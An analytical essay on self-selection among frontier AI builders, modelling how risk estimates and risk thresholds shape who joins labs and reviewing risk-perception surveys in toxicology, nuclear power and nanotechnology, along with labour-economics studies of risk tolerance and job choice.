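A builder's high risk estimate is evidence of a high threshold. Every entrant who puts the risk at 20% has a threshold of 30%, while the entrants who put it at 2% are evenly split between the high and low thresholds. The two traits were unrelated in the whole pool, but they have a correlation of 0.5 among entrants because everyone with a high estimate and a low threshold stayed out. If thresholds alone decided who joined, the builders who spoke most openly about the danger would also be the most willing to accept it.

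The number of worried builders depends on how common high thresholds are. If only one person in ten has the 30% threshold, the entrants' average estimate drops to 3.6%, and one entrant in eleven puts the risk at 20%. So if a lab has many worried employees, probably either high thresholds are fairly common in its recruiting pool or some employees joined for another reason.

Bad news about risk would change which builders stay. Suppose an accident adds four percentage points to everybody's estimate. People whose estimate was 2% now say 6%, and those among them with a threshold of 5% resign. The average estimate among the remaining builders rises from 8% to 15%, and their average threshold rises from 22% to 30%. The staff would sound more worried, but they would also be more willing, on average, to accept risk.

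### People who expect others to build it anyway

So far each person has decided as though advanced AI depended on them, which hardly anyone at a frontier lab believes. If other people will build it anyway, both the gain and the catastrophe are possible whether or not this person joins. What matters to them is the difference between p₁, the risk if they take part, and p₀, the risk if they don't. If B is what they get out of the job itself, in the same units as G and L, joining is worthwhile when

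p₁ − p₀ < B/(G + L).

Someone who wants no personal benefit from the job will join if they expect to lower the risk at all, however high they think it is. A person who thinks catastrophe is 60% likely, and who would never have started such a project, can join because they believe their help will lower the figure to 59%. Someone can therefore work at a frontier lab despite having a high risk estimate and a low risk appetite.

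In the four-group example, this reasoning draws in the worried and cautious group, who would otherwise stay out. If half of them join, the entrants' average risk estimate rises from 8% to 9.7%, and if all of them join, selection on risk estimates disappears. Selection acts instead on people's confidence in their own good influence, since the most confident are the ones who join. They will tend to overrate that influence, for the same reason that the winner of an auction for an oil field tends to overrate the field.

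People whose work slightly increases the risk of extinction also meet the condition if the job pays well. Suppose an engineer's work raises that risk by one in a million. Jones values an American life at around $10 million, so the added danger to the engineer herself is equivalent to a loss of about $10, which any salary would cover. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although he is wary of relying on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Jones similarly writes that AI labs "do not internalize the risks to all of us", and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety.

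On the *If Anyone Builds It* site, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a researcher who thinks that OpenAI will probably destroy the world with or without him, and that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down, so he may as well take the salary. They think this account oversimplifies most people's psychology, but include it partly because some lab employees say outright that the race is inevitable and they might as well enjoy it.

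People who believe that others will build frontier AI anyway are partly predicting the behaviour of people who reason as they do. Suppose each of five labs would stop if the other four did. Each is right that stopping alone would achieve little, yet all five might prefer that everyone stopped. Each new lab that enters the race for this reason strengthens the next founder's reason to do the same. Häggström compares such conduct to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both would do better by cooperating. He adds that explaining a behaviour does not excuse it.

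### People who do not count replacement as a loss

All of this assumes that a person regards human extinction as a loss, but a few prominent people in AI seem to doubt that it is one. The *If Anyone Builds It* site quotes an account of a quarrel between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. In this account, Page expected humans to merge with machines and different kinds of intelligence to compete, with the best one winning. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". The site also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked an audience whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, given that humans had succeeded other forms of life.

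Neither quotation shows how large a risk the speaker would accept. The account of the quarrel mostly paraphrases Page, and Sutton was asking people to consider a question. Jasmine Sun got the impression from her interviews that few lab researchers hold this attitude.

If someone is truly indifferent to replacement, L is zero and the threshold is 100%. Most versions of the view are probably less absolute, because they depend on what would replace us. A person who thinks the loss of humanity would be 19 times as large as the gain from success has a threshold of 5%. If he also thinks there is a 90% chance that the machines' own lives would fully make up for that loss, his expected loss falls to 1.9 times the gain, and his threshold rises to about 34%.

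Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the belief behind that 90%. They agree with Page and Sutton that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy, but they deny that greater intelligence brings greater goodness. They therefore expect a race to superintelligence to end badly even by standards that give humans no special status. The disagreement is partly factual, so evidence about the goals AI systems develop could shift it.

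People who accept humanity's replacement by machines can also be hard to identify in surveys. One might think replacement is likely and still report a p(doom) of 2%, because he wouldn't call it doom.

### What would tell these people apart

Builders who joined because they think the risk is low should behave differently from those who joined because they are willing to accept a high risk when new evidence suggests the danger is greater, or when someone proposes a halt that would bind every lab.

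| Why the person builds | Stated risk | Response to evidence of greater danger | Response to a binding halt for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the risk is low | Low | Leaves or slows down once their estimate passes their threshold | Opposes it as unnecessary |
| Accepts a high risk for the benefits | Low or high | Carries on unless the risk passes a high threshold | Opposes it, because the gamble still looks good |
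| Expects others to build it anyway | Often high | Carries on unless their own work seems to add to the danger | Supports it |
| Does not count replacement as a loss | Low or high, depending on what they call doom | Carries on unless the successors look worthless | Opposes it |

Stated risk estimates are the easiest of these measures to collect but the least useful for telling builders apart. Two builders might both put the risk at 20% and both stay after an accident, one because she accepts that risk and the other because he thinks his leaving would change nothing. The second should be more willing to support a halt that binds everyone, because rivals could no longer go ahead without him.

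Yudkowsky and Soares apply a test to builders who say that China would otherwise develop advanced AI first. They argue that people who sincerely thought it would be horrible for either side to build it would at least bring up an international treaty. The test is reasonable but imperfect, because a sincere person might not mention a treaty if she thinks nobody could enforce it, while an insincere one might endorse a treaty because he is sure it will never happen. Spending money on lobbying for a halt, or offering to let inspectors into the data centres, would be better evidence of sincerity than a statement of support.

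The halt also has to be long, because the formula G/(G + L) compares building AI now with never building it. A short pause keeps most of the gain and gives safety researchers time to lower the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is willing to accept large risks in his models, yet in many of them the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment. A builder's support for a brief pause is therefore weak evidence of their risk appetite.

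People often have several of these motives at once. A researcher may think the risk is moderate, want the benefits, and believe that a rival would do worse. A halt might then turn her against AI development, or might only make her hesitate.

### Risking oneself and risking others

AI builders who underestimate the danger might change course if they had better information. Those with a high risk appetite may already have the facts right, and the objection to them is that they accept a risk on behalf of everyone alive, whereas a motorcyclist who tolerates danger mostly endangers himself.

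A gamble that is good for a builder may be bad for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that under a simple model, a risk of a few percent can easily be rational for humanity as a whole, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques therefore will not always reduce the total danger. A company that accepts risks of up to 30% will hold back if it faces a risk of 40%. If a new technique lowers that risk to 25%, the company goes ahead, and the world faces a 25% risk that it would otherwise have avoided.

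Häggström treats this as a question of consent. The taxi driver in his example asks his passengers before he jumps the bridge, whereas Sam Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives may depend on his decisions. But the medical rule of informed consent is hard to apply to large engineering projects. Almost nothing would get built if every affected person could refuse, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent if they can't. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks no country has come close to holding such an election.

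Bostrom gives the most developed reply, arguing that holding back also puts other people's lives at risk. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because the patient is going to die without treatment.

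In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if all goes well. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, doing so increases their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when x is below 97%. This limit is again G/(G + L), with a gain G of 1,360 years and a loss L of 40. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

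The 97% limit is based only on life expectancy, and people value other things too. It also rests on the assumption that a life of 1,400 years is exactly 35 times as good as one of 40, but Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. His later versions account for this with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, which lowers the limit for these two lifespans only to about 93%. His fuller models also include a risk that falls over time as safety research advances, and under them waiting is the better choice in many cases where the simple model would favor an immediate launch.

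Bostrom also points out that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and should want superintelligence sooner. In Jones's model, people in poor countries should likewise accept larger gambles for higher living standards. A builder with a high threshold for acceptable risk could therefore be closer to a dying patient's interests than a healthy, prosperous critic is. This weakens any argument that compares builders with the public of a rich country and treats that public's level of caution as correct.

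In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what people care about. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, but he offers no survey. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom concedes that considering only existing people is one component of a fuller view, not a position he would defend as correct overall.

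Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He would settle for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, so no single person would have a veto. A defender of rapid development could object that the majority might then deny a dying minority a cure. That would be a real harm, but letting a company decide leaves the conflict between the two groups in place and gives neither a say. Bostrom's own comparison to surgery also favours asking, because a surgeon who thinks an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's permission.

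## How practitioners in hazardous fields judge their own field's risks

Few people probably wrote down a risk estimate before joining a frontier lab, so there is little direct evidence about who joins. There is more evidence from older fields. Since around 1990, social scientists have asked toxicologists, nuclear plant workers and nanotechnology researchers how dangerous they consider their own fields, and compared their answers with those of outsiders. Practitioners usually see less danger than the public does.

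Practitioners could be calmer than the public about their field's risks for several reasons. People who never worried much about a technology may be more likely to make a career of it, which is a selection effect. Practitioners may know facts that rightly lower their estimates, or they may have grown used to the hazard over years in which nothing went wrong. Their salaries and reputations may also depend on the technology, which gives them an interest in believing it safe. These explanations can all produce the same survey answers, but they have different implications. If knowledge explains the gap, for instance, the public should change its mind.

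### Practitioners and the public

In toxicology, some of the gap clearly comes from knowledge. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a survey from the early 1990s in which 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, answered the same questions about chemicals. Toxicologists work on the principle that a chemical's harm depends on the dose, whereas many residents seemed to think that even a small exposure to a carcinogen was almost certain to harm them. Fewer than half of the residents recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer, and in a national sample fewer than a quarter did. Someone who corrects that mistake will justifiably worry less about chemicals. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports a repeat of the survey in Canada, where toxicologists again saw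 far less risk than the public.

In *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* (1993), Kivimäki and Kalimo asked 428 employees of a nuclear power plant questions from earlier surveys. The employees rated nuclear plants as safer than the public did and thought a serious accident was less likely. They considered their own jobs no more dangerous than workers in other industries considered theirs.

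But people can also judge a risk to be low without any special knowledge of it. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and 1,098 members of the public in Colorado and New Mexico for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report for Sandia National Laboratories. On a five-point scale, 65% of the public but only 28% of the scientists thought that transporting nuclear waste carried "extreme risk" or "a lot of risk". Members of business associations (37%) and state legislators (27%) answered much as the scientists did, while members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were closer to the public (71%). Few of the business people or legislators can have been experts on radiation. Many of the scientists weren't either, because the sample included biologists, geologists and medical researchers.

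Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, also doubted that knowledge explains much. *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (Sjöberg, 1992) reported that members of the public who know more about a risk tend to judge it smaller, but that the correlation is typically only about 0.2. Knowledge would then account for about 4% of the variation in perceived risk. It could still be a cause of the gap between experts and the public, because experts and the public differ in knowledge much more than members of the public differ from each other.

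Gene Rowe and George Wright (2001) questioned whether research had established that experts and lay people judge risk differently. Experts and the public differ in more than expertise, which is one reason for caution. In the Portland survey, men and better-educated people worried somewhat less about chemicals. Toxicologists are better educated than the average Portland resident, and in the early 1990s they were probably more often male, so sex and education, rather than knowledge of toxicology, may explain part of the gap.

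Experts sometimes see more danger than the public does. Sjöberg points out that they warn about smoking, drinking and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in homes, while much of the public takes little notice. He distinguishes "protectors", who warn people about risks, from "promoters", who worry about the consequences of excessive caution. In his view, what experts say about a risk seems to be correlated with the role they have accepted. For example, earthquake specialists, who would receive some of any extra funding for seismic safety, complain that governments spend too little on it.

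### Employers within one discipline

Comparing people who have the same training but different employers removes much of the difference in knowledge. Neil and colleagues found what they called an affiliation bias, in which toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) found the same pattern in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, which analysed 312 questionnaires from members of the British Toxicology Society. Respondents generally judged the risks to be quite low, but those in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in academic posts.

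Company leaders may see even less risk than their field's scientists do. Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, surveyed 19 senior managers of a major British chemical company, who rated the risks of chemicals lower than the British toxicologists did. The managers probably knew less toxicology, so greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference. However, 19 managers from one company are weak evidence about executives in general.

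Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith's *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993) found similar differences in views of nuclear risks among 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same people as in the Sandia report. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of discipline, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations, for private research laboratories or as business consultants. Willingness to impose risks on people who had not consented also differed by type of employer, so scientists' appetite for risk, as well as their estimates of it, may vary with where they work.

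Given these comparisons, knowledge is unlikely to explain everything, but they do not show whether the rest is due to selection or self-interest. In the American survey, industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than other toxicologists that animal tests predict effects on humans. But when a test was said to show that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to be less confident that the result applied to humans. This may well be self-serving reasoning, but an honest person who already thought that few chemicals cause cancer would also doubt a positive result. Suppose a test flags 80% of the chemicals that cause cancer in humans and 20% of those that don't. A toxicologist who believes that one chemical in five causes cancer should conclude from a positive result that this one has a 50% chance of doing so. If she believes that only one in a hundred does, she should put the chance at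 4%.

Two researchers at a frontier lab who see the same alarming experiment, and trust it equally, may also reasonably draw different conclusions because one arrived with a lower risk estimate. Selection at entry can therefore affect how a lab's staff interpret evidence years later, even if nobody has a financial motive to ignore it.

### Developers, safety scientists and regulators in nanotechnology

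Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale so small that they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 404 nanotechnology experts in the United States and Canada in 2010. The sample included 180 scientists and engineers in nanotechnology research (developers, for short), 121 researchers who studied the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment, and 103 people who worked on the subject in government, mostly at regulatory agencies. These groups are close to the ones we would want to compare for AI: people who build a technology and equally serious people who study or regulate its dangers.

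| | Developers | Safety scientists | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say the benefits greatly outweigh the risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Answer "don't know" to that question | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Average score on a combined risk index | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Share who are men | 89% | 60% | 65% |
| Trained only in physical sciences | 85% | 14% | 6% |

The index combines risk ratings for 14 uses and situations, from computer chips to workplace exposure. Of the three groups, developers gave the lowest average rating to all 14 and regulators generally gave the highest, although the groups largely agreed about which were riskier than others. Developers and regulators differed on the index by a little under half a standard deviation. Only 16% of the developers contacted replied, compared with about a third of the other two groups. If the developers who cared most about safety were the most likely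 to reply, the true gap is larger.

Beaudrie and colleagues then tested whether group membership still mattered after accounting for other characteristics. Group membership alone explained only 4% of the variation in the index. The difference between developers and safety scientists was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for sex, education and year of degree. The difference between developers and regulators was no longer significant once they also adjusted for discipline and type of employer. The full model explained 39% of the variation, and its best predictor was how risky a person considered ten other technologies and products, such as nuclear power, vaccines and pesticides. People who favoured precautionary regulation, or who thought the risks of nanomaterials were new and uncertain, also saw more danger.

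The researchers conclude that individual attitudes explain the gap better than group membership does. This is consistent with selection, which would work through just such attitudes. If people who distrust new technologies in general avoid developing nanomaterials, adjusting for that distrust will remove the gap that selection has created. However, the survey can't show whether people held these attitudes before they chose their careers.

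These data offer little evidence that familiarity explains the gap. The share of working time people spent on nanotechnology did not help predict how risky they thought it was. People with older degrees saw slightly less risk than recent graduates, but this could equally reflect familiarity or a difference between generations. Corporate salaries can't explain much of the gap either, because 82% of the developers worked at universities. Academics do, however, also have grants and reputations to protect.

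Nanotechnology also supplies the best-known counterexample to the idea that practitioners are less worried than the public. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared US surveys of nanoscientists and the general public. The nanoscientists expected more benefits but were significantly more concerned about some pollution and long-term health issues. Their survey covered 363 leading researchers, according to the press release *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* (2007). More than 30% of them thought the technology might endanger human health, compared with 20% of the public, according to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007). Scheufele explained that the scientists were saying nobody had done the research, not that they knew of problems.

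The scientists were more worried than the public about some hazards but less worried about others. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's nanotechnology programme, about one in twenty scientists regarded "nanobots", or microscopic robots, as a risk, compared with one in ten members of the public. Scientists may have worried more about hazards that they knew nobody had tested for, and less about ones they considered science fiction. This fits the knowledge explanation and also shows that knowledge can raise an estimate of risk.

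Ten months before Scheufele's article, the same journal published a letter with the opposite result. In *Risks and nanotechnology*, Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues (2007) reported that the public was more concerned than experts and industry. Whether experts or the public are more concerned may depend on which experts, public and hazards a survey covers.

How worried practitioners appear also depends on the comparison group. Beaudrie and colleagues sampled their developers by a method that Scheufele's team had used, which selects researchers who wrote frequently cited nanotechnology papers. Similar researchers were therefore more worried than the public about certain hazards in Scheufele's survey, and less worried than safety scientists and regulators in Beaudrie's. AI builders could also be more worried than the public but less worried than safety specialists, so surveys that compare them with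 the public can't settle the self-selection argument.

### Attitudes before training

Sjöberg proposed selection as an alternative to the usual assumption that expertise makes people calmer. Experts might form a view of a risk first and then decide to study the subject partly because of that view. He cites his research with Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg on Swedish students aged 18 and 19 in their last year of school. Students in the science and technology programmes, which supply future nuclear engineers, were much less concerned about nuclear risks than other students, although they had not yet gained expert knowledge. The gap between programmes was larger than the gap between boys and girls.

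This is the most direct evidence of selection from any of these fields, because these students had never worked in the industry and had no income from it. But science students had already taken more physics than their classmates, and some may have picked up their attitudes from parents who were engineers. Nobody checked which of the 380 students later went to work in nuclear power. Economics students were also among the least concerned, and few of them can have been planning to work in the industry. The school programmes may have sorted students by a broad confidence in technology and industry, of which their view of nuclear power was only one part. The business people in the Sandia survey would fit that pattern.

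Another Swedish result suggests that broad confidence only partly explains specialists' low ratings of risk. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a 1994 study in which specialists in nuclear waste and radiation gave low ratings to all the hazards of nuclear technology, but rated radon as high as the public did. The specialists can't have been unconcerned about radiation in general. They may have known that radon was the greater danger, or they may have been protective of the technology they worked on, whereas radon comes out of the ground and no nuclear company has to defend it.

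### Following the same people over time

A single survey of practitioners combines the effects of who joined, who left and how the views of those who stayed changed. Suppose the public rates a hazard at 50 on a 100-point scale, and 100 people entering the industry rate it at an average of 40 on their first day. Over the next ten years, 20 people whose first-day ratings averaged 60 leave. The remaining 80 started at an average of 35 and have since fallen to 30. A survey of them now would find a 20-point gap between staff and the public. Ten of those points come from who joined, five from who left and five from changes of mind among those who stayed. Someone who sees only the total gap might attribute all of it to complacency developed on the job.

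Employees who worry most about accidents may be more likely to leave. In the nuclear plant survey, employees who thought a serious accident more likely were less committed to the organisation. If less committed employees resign more often, the workforce will gradually lose its most worried members. Low commitment could also cause the worry, since a person who has fallen out with an employer may come to think worse of its safety.

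The four explanations make different predictions about what researchers would find with better designs.

| Explanation | Before entry | Same discipline, different employers | Same people over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Future practitioners already see less risk | Recruits differ from the first day | Opinions stay fairly stable, but worried people may leave |
| Knowledge | No gap until training starts | Little difference | Opinions move during training, in either direction |
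| Familiarity | No gap | People closest to the hazard see the least risk | Worry fades over uneventful years and returns after an accident |
| Interest | No gap | Staff of firms that profit from the technology see less risk | Worry falls when a person joins such a firm and rises when they leave |

The best test of selection is to measure people's beliefs before they enter a field. Comparing employers within a discipline is a good test of whether knowledge is enough to explain the gap in risk judgments. Separating selection from self-interest requires following people as they change jobs. If university toxicologists who move to industry were already less worried about risks than their colleagues before the move, that would be selection. If they were typical beforehand and less worried two years later, their new surroundings must have changed them.

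The surveys described here cover either working practitioners, at a single point in time, or students who have not started work, and none follows the same people from one stage to the next. Together they suggest that selection contributes to practitioners' lower estimates, but they can't show how much of the gap it explains.

### How far AI resembles these fields

If AI builders differ from people who study the dangers of AI about as much as nanotechnology developers differ from regulators, the effect on risk estimates would be moderate. In the earlier worked example, a gap of that size would lower a risk estimate of 10% to about 5%, which in log-odds is less than half the shift that a uniform acceptance threshold of 5% produced. This is a rough guide, because a score on a nanotechnology index isn't a probability of catastrophe and the regulators had selected themselves too.

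The effect could well be larger in AI because the evidence about risk is weaker. Toxicologists have measured the doses that harm animals, and nuclear engineers have records of equipment failures and accidents, but nobody has comparable data on human extinction from AI. Neil and colleagues thought affiliation bias arose naturally from scientific ambiguity, and Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews and values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise. The evidence for this is mixed, however. In the Sandia survey, political ideology was an important predictor of legislators' views of nuclear risks but not of scientists' views.

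The lack of an accident record also weakens the reply that builders are calmer because they know more. A toxicologist who says that a trace of a carcinogen is unlikely to cause cancer can point to the dose. A builder may understand how a model works far better than his critics do, and that should give his opinion some weight, but he has no similar measurement to support his claim that catastrophe is unlikely.

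Familiarity could mislead AI developers more than it misleads nuclear workers. An operator who has run the same reactor safely for twenty years has learned something about that reactor. AI developers work with a series of models, each replaced by a more capable one, and the fear is mostly about systems more capable than any so far. Five uneventful years would make a developer calmer but would provide little evidence about those systems.

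The clearest difference between AI and the chemical industry is that some AI developers, including Amodei, report a high risk, while the chemical managers in Mertz's survey thought most of their industry's risks were small. Commercial incentives may also differ, since a chemical company gains nothing by calling its product deadly, but an AI company might impress investors by calling its technology powerful enough to be dangerous.

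Nanotechnology is the nearest parallel, because its scientists were both hopeful about the benefits and worried about the hazards. *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies* cites surveys in which industry leaders perceived a great deal of uncertainty and risk, while many reported that they did not follow cautious health and safety practices. People who acknowledge a danger do not necessarily act on it, so their risk estimates alone do not show how cautiously they work.

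Researchers who modify dangerous viruses might be a better comparison than any of these groups, since an accident in their work could also harm people far outside the laboratory. However, comparable surveys of them are hard to find. Most of the surveys of other fields date from the 1990s, and Beaudrie and colleagues collected their responses in 2010, when hardly anyone could have chosen a career at a frontier AI lab.

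## Whether risk-tolerant people choose risky work

The surveys of toxicologists, nuclear workers and nanotechnologists mostly recorded how dangerous people thought their field was, not how much danger they would accept. Labour economists have measured willingness to take risks, and find that people who are more willing are more likely to have jobs with uncertain pay and to start businesses. Most of the differences are modest, though, and the studies concern risks to a person's own money or life, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

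### Measuring willingness to take risks

The simplest way to measure risk tolerance is to ask people about it. In 2004, respondents to the German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual survey of about 22,000 people, rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (fully prepared).

The other common method is a lottery. The same survey had people imagine they had won €100,000 and could invest some or all of it, with equal chances of doubling the amount invested or losing half. Each euro invested returns €1.25 on average, so anyone who holds money back is giving up expected winnings for safety. If the prize is all a person owns, the best fraction to invest, a, satisfies

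((1 + a)/(1 − a/2))^γ = 2,

where γ is the same coefficient of risk aversion that Jones used. Someone with γ = 1 should invest half of the prize, and someone with γ = 2 about a quarter. Only people with γ of 0.5 or less should invest everything. People with other savings can afford to invest more of the prize, so this calculation makes them look less cautious than they are.

The lottery has the advantage of fixing the odds. Caliendo, Fossen and Kritikos (2006) point out in *Risk Attitudes of Nascent Entrepreneurs* that answers on the scale may also depend on how risky people think things are. A motorcyclist who believes riding is safe might call himself cautious.

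Both methods have some experimental support. Caliendo and his co-authors cite a field experiment in which 450 adults made risky choices for real money. The adults' answers on the scale predicted those choices well and were strongly correlated with their answers to the €100,000 question. *Cross-sectional Earnings Risk and Occupational Sorting* (Bonin, Dohmen and colleagues, 2006) reports that the scale also predicts smoking, traffic offences and self-employment better than hypothetical lotteries do. However, this may be partly because the scale picks up beliefs about danger, since someone who thinks cigarettes are harmless can smoke without any appetite for risk.

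### Three reasons to take a dangerous job

Suppose a roofing job pays €2,000 a year more than a warehouse job but adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of death each year. Anna knows the odds and would have accepted the risk for €1,000. Ben would want €4,000 for a risk of that size, but he thinks the odds are only 1 in 20,000, so he would accept €1,000. Carla knows the odds and would also want €4,000, but the warehouse isn't hiring and she has no other offer.

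All three become roofers, but only Anna has an unusual appetite for risk. Ben is misinformed about the danger, and Carla lacks alternatives. Researchers who surveyed only their occupation could not tell them apart. They would also need to know each person's attitude to risk, beliefs about the danger, and other job options.

### Jobs with uncertain pay

Bonin and his co-authors compared men's answers on the 0–10 scale with how unpredictable pay was in their occupations. They predicted each man's pay from his education, experience, occupation and other factors, then measured how widely actual pay in each occupation varied around those predictions. Their main sample was full-time employed men aged 25 to 55.

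Men who were more willing to take risks tended to work in occupations with less predictable pay, but the relationship was very weak. In a sample of 4,094 men, willingness to take risks on its own explained 0.4% of the variation in occupational earnings risk, a correlation of about 0.06. A man at the top of the scale for willingness to take risks would typically work in an occupation where the spread in pay was only a few percent larger than for a man at the bottom.

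The relationship looks much stronger across occupations than across individuals. Average willingness to take risks explained about a fifth of the variation in earnings risk across 28 broad occupational groups, but only about 5% across 102 narrower ones. Averaging removes most of the differences between people in the same occupation, so these comparisons are weak evidence of how much risk attitude determines one person's choice.

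The main weakness is that these men already had their jobs when they answered. Working in an unpredictable occupation may have led some of them to see themselves as risk-takers. Bonin and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the link should be strongest among the most experienced workers. They found a clear link only among men in mid-career, and no significant link among the most or least experienced. They suggest that workers need time to discover their talents and find a suitable occupation. That would explain the result for the least experienced men, but it's harder to see why the link should disappear later.

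### A laboratory choice between safe and risky pay

An experiment can give everyone the same alternatives and measure ability before the choice. In *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting* (Dohmen and Falk, 2011), 360 students at the University of Bonn multiplied one-digit by two-digit numbers in their heads. After five minutes of paid practice, they chose how to be paid for another ten minutes. One option was always a fixed 400 points, worth €6.80, and the other was one of three kinds of variable pay.

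| Alternative to the fixed payment | Share who chose it | Average practice score of those who chose it | Average practice score of those who took fixed pay | Effect of one more point on the 0–10 risk scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per correct answer | 61% | 27.3 | 13.8 | +5.3 percentage points |
| Contest against one opponent, paying 1,300 points or nothing | 50% | 26.0 | 16.4 | +8.7 percentage points |
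| Half of a pair's joint earnings | 63% | 25.9 | 14.9 | No significant effect |

The effects of risk attitude are differences between people with the same practice score. They are much larger than any in the study of German workers, perhaps because the students had a simple choice and no career to consider. Risk attitude mattered most for the contest, where the outcome was least certain.

Ability still strongly influenced the choice. One more correct answer in practice raised the chance of choosing payment per answer by 4.4 percentage points, and the students who chose it had solved about twice as many problems as those who didn't. Many of the students who chose it took little risk, since they could expect to earn more than 400 points.

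Risk attitude mattered mainly for undecided students. Among those who took longer than the median time to choose between fixed pay and payment per answer, each point on the scale raised the chance of choosing payment per answer by 7.6 percentage points. Risk attitude had no effect among those who decided faster. If AI researchers are similar, it would have little influence on people already eager to join a frontier lab or firmly opposed to joining one.

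The students also guessed how many others in their session had outscored them, and could earn money for accurate guesses. Among students of equal ability, those who ranked themselves one place higher were about 3 percentage points more likely to enter the contest, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. Researchers who don't measure overconfidence can therefore mistake it for a taste for risk.

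The stakes were small, with average earnings of about €21. The students also answered the risk questions at the end, after they had learned what they had earned, so a student who had just won 1,300 points might have felt bolder than usual. The experiment included a lottery with real money, but several students gave inconsistent answers, so Dohmen and Falk relied on the scale.

They then looked for the same pattern in the German panel, using regular formal performance reviews as a rough proxy for variable pay. Each additional point on the risk scale was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of having such reviews. This is closer to the weak relationship in the occupational data than to the laboratory result, and again people's jobs may have influenced their attitudes to risk.

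### Jobs with a risk of death

Risk of death is more relevant to AI catastrophe than unpredictable pay is. DeLeire and Levy (2004), in *Worker Sorting and the Risk of Death on the Job*, tested whether people with a strong aversion to dying at work choose safer occupations. They had no direct measure of risk attitude, so they used family structure instead, reasoning that people raising children would be less willing to accept danger for higher wages. They modelled how occupational choice depended on the risk of injury and other features of the job.

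Among both women and men, single parents were the most averse to dangerous occupations. Differences in the risk of death between occupations accounted for about a quarter of the tendency of men and women to work in different occupations. That figure covers every reason men and women might respond differently to danger, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of being a single parent.

Family structure is an indirect measure of risk tolerance. A single mother may have been willing to take risks before she had children and become careful because they depend on her. In the terms used earlier, her loss L has grown, which lowers her acceptance threshold even if her temperament is the same. She may also avoid mining or logging because the hours and locations make childcare difficult. Still, the result suggests that people consider the risk of death when they choose work, and that their responsibilities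 to others affect how much risk they accept.

### Starting a business

Studies of entrepreneurs often compare people who already run a business with employees. That leaves out the entrepreneurs who failed, and success may have made the rest bolder. Caliendo and his co-authors avoided much of this problem by using risk attitudes recorded in 2004 to predict who would become self-employed by 2005. Their sample contained 8,708 people who were not self-employed at the start, and 147 of them became self-employed.

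People who said they would put €80,000 or €100,000 of the imaginary prize into the risky asset were 3.0 percentage points more likely to become self-employed than people who would invest nothing, a large effect given that the average rate of entry was 1.6%. People who would invest between €20,000 and €60,000 were not significantly more likely to become self-employed than those who would invest nothing. The comparison adjusts for factors including education, age, income from capital and whether the person's father was self-employed.

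The effect came mainly from the most risk-tolerant people. Those who would invest the full €100,000 were 7.6 percentage points more likely to become self-employed than those who would invest nothing. Among people who already ran businesses, 21% reported a high general willingness to take risks, compared with 9% of employees, but the two groups' average coefficients of risk aversion did not differ significantly. Selection can therefore add unusually bold people to a group without making its typical member much bolder. This could matter for AI if a few founders decide what to build, just as the lowest risk estimate matters in the unilateralist's curse.

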